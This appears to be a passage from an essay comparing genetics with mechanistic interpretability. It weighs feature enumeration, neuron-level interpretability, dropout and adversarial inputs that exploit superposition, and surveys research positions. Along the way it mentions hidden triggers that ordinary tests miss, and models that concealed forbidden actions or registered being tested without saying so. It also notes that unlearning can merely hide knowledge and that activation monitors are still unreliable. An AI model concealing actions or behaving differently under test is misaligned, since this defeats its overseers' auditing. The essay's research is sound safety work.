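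Lists are much less helpful if the danger comes from a combination of useful parts. For example, a mixture of foreign and native galactose genes probably poisoned yeast cells, but each gene works well with the right partners, so there is no single poison gene that a biologist could find and remove.

Deception may also arise from a combination of features that each have harmless uses. A model that writes good fiction probably has features for what a character believes, for false statements and for hidden motives. A model that teaches well needs to represent what its reader does not know. Finding all of these features in a model would not show that it deceives people, and removing them would damage abilities that users want.

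Defenders of enumeration can reasonably answer that they never intended to stop at a list of features. *Toy Models* compares features to the variables in a computer's memory and says that researchers need features to understand the weights that connect them. A programmer who knows every variable still has to read the instructions, but can often prove from them, without testing every combination, that two variables never combine in a harmful way. Olah similarly argues that claims about a small enough circuit in a neural network become a matter of mathematical reasoning.

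**The genetics record therefore suggests that a list of features alone is not enough to explain a network, but it does not show that a list with a full account of the connections would fail.** Such an account would still be very large. Olah hopes that features form families, which would let researchers understand millions of them as people understand a large but well-organised database. Biology offers some support for this hope. Costanzo and colleagues organised hundreds of thousands of yeast interactions into pathways and processes, and three groups of strains described growth on galactose more simply than a long list of interactions would have. But these summaries help biologists understand typical cells, and nobody has used them to prove that a cell can never do something.

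### Exact experiments

Networks are much easier to experiment on than cells. A researcher can read every weight, record every activation, change any of them by an exact amount and repeat the run thousands of times. Yeast geneticists need robots and replicate colonies to approximate this, and human geneticists cannot do it at all. Many disputes in genetics, such as whether a five-way interaction term is noise or whether an unmeasured variant explains an interaction, would be easier to settle if the equivalent question were asked of a network.

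Researchers can run exact experiments on neural networks, which is the best reason to think that the history of genetics is too pessimistic a guide. Biologists took decades to find out how Gal3, Gal80 and Gal4 regulate one another, partly because they had to infer each step from indirect measurements. Exact experiments do not reduce the number of combinations, though, and researchers still have to work out which inputs to try.

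### Are neurons natural units?

Unlike genes, whose boundaries biologists discovered, a network's features depend on how researchers choose to divide its activations. Ma and colleagues found that an additive model fits random mixtures of the same features less well than the features themselves. An apparent interaction may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong units.

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that a network's own neurons are better units of explanation than most people had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata separates each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had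 started at OpenAI, using weaker tools on a different model, found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers mistook ordinary growth for superposition. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. He also warns that the percentages depend on the researcher's thresholds, especially for weak activations.

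Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested a related claim at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels, though the two prompts have little in common. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

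These results make a complete list look more achievable than it did in 2022, but they provide less evidence about whether the effects of neurons add up. A gene can have one clear job and still interact strongly with other genes, as *GAL3* does. Shone and Dunlap also found that a researcher usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so people can still interpret the mechanism, but ablating them one at a time would make each look unimportant.

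The exceptions also matter more for safety than for ordinary explanation. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, so 2 to 4 per cent of their poles is 65,000 to 130,000. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare "Tornado" mode. A researcher who checked only the neuron's common activations could easily miss the rare mode.

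Another open question is how many neurons work at the same time. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model's layers, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same limit on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so about 400 times as many pairs could interact on any one token.

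All these measurements depend on the choice of text, just as an additive fit depends on variant frequencies. testingthewaters (2026) raises this problem in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, and notes that interpretability research began partly out of concern about new behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary web text may look complicated on inputs chosen to make a model misbehave.

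### Recombination and training

Sexual reproduction may make the effects of genes more additive than those of a network's parts. Sex shuffles variants into new combinations each generation, so a variant that helps only alongside one particular variant is soon separated from it. Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues argued in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (2008) that sex therefore favours variants that perform well across many genetic backgrounds, whereas selection without sex favours whole combinations.

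Training has no exact counterpart to genetic recombination. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all of a network's weights together, and each component always has the same neighbours. This makes a network more like an asexual lineage, and its parts could come to depend on one another in very specific ways. If they do, additive models would work less well for networks than they do in human genetics.

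The nearest equivalent is dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step. In *Dropout* (2014), their full account of the technique, Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues cited Livnat's theory as a motivation, because each unit has to learn to work with a random sample of the others. Dropout should also encourage backups, but it is not their only source. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that language models compensate for ablated layers even when trained without dropout.

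Varied inputs may have some of the same effect as recombination. A feature that represents French text is active alongside thousands of different subjects, so training should favour a version that is useful with most of them. This argument does not apply to combinations absent from the training data.

Defining the units is also a problem for the comparison with evolution. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts with the idea that circuits are units of selection that survive or disappear during training, but ends up treating where one circuit stops and another starts as the main problem. Biologists have also debated the unit of selection, but they at least know what parents pass on to their offspring.

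### Rare inputs and deliberate attacks

Heritability describes typical variation in a population, but a safety guarantee has to hold for even the least typical inputs. Some variants of the gene *RYR1*, for example, rarely cause trouble in daily life but can lead to a fatal rise in body temperature under certain anaesthetics. In a population without those anaesthetics, the variants would explain almost none of the differences in health. Similarly, if a model has a hidden trigger, tests without the trigger won't reveal the behaviour it causes.

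People can also search for rare inputs on purpose. In a simplified model from *Toy Models*, a network without superposition computes its first feature from the input with weights $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, the weights are more like $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots)$, where each $\epsilon$ is a small amount of interference from an unrelated feature. An attacker can push all the small terms in the harmful direction at once. For an attack of fixed size, the largest possible effect is proportional to

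$$\sqrt{1 + n\epsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of interfering features. If 800 features each interfere by 0.1, the attack is three times as effective as it would be without them. In the paper's experiments, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

No interaction is needed here, because the small effects add. Someone who lists only each feature's main role could miss the combined effect of the small ones. On random inputs the small effects would mostly cancel, so an average over ordinary text would give little sign of the weakness. This is also why *Toy Models* says that understanding features within a narrow set of inputs is not enough for safety.

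### Positions on complete reverse engineering

Bereska and Gavves define mechanistic interpretability by its aim of completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode would. Olah has been its most influential defender. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals, he asked for progress towards turning trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch unanticipated safety problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Olah's programme as an attempt to open the black box and "understand all its pieces".

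In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah compares circuits to small veins and asks whether networks also have something like a heart or a respiratory system. He notes that biologists studied heredity successfully before they knew about DNA, and argues that a theory of the small parts can show where a theory of the whole will fail. This fairly describes the history of genetics. Breeders predicted the response to selection without knowing any genes, but biologists needed the mechanism to explain why strains with a foreign *GAL1/7/10* cluster did not fit the general model.

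Cammarata is also optimistic, but he wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, with many AI agents running experiments, instead of trying to extract a complete list of hypothesised features. He compares a growing neuron to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. His case rests mainly on observations of networks, so it would hold even if the biological comparison were poor.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the attempt to explain networks by their parts. They argue that large models are complex systems whose behaviour people cannot compress into a short mechanistic account, and that years of trying have produced little of practical use. Meteorologists, they point out, do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists do not explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They prefer top-down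 research that starts from a model's overall representations and behaviour.

Genetics gives this argument only partial support. Polygenic scores and breeding show that people can predict a complex system without understanding its mechanisms. But knowing a single part can help people intervene, as with the enzyme that cholesterol-lowering drugs block, even if nobody ever identifies all the parts. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) also defends the field against such dismissals and says that its success stories are multiplying quickly.

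Two leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely, without concluding that it is impossible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned to problems where it could help directly and measure its progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

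Both announcements give practical reasons that don't depend on an analogy with biology. According to Lindsey, recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult to produce. Lindsey had already used biological language as lead author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), so the change of priorities is not a rejection of the comparison.

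Some newer tools do not need a list of parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have kept much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it.

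Other tools use parts without requiring a complete set. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a safety test that only asked the model questions could have missed.

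Such tools check the inputs that occur rather than providing a guarantee about every possible input. A monitor that reads activations as a model runs has to detect a dangerous combination of features when it appears, but the dangerous combinations don't all have to be predicted in advance. Anthropic already uses monitors based on text descriptions of activations, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.
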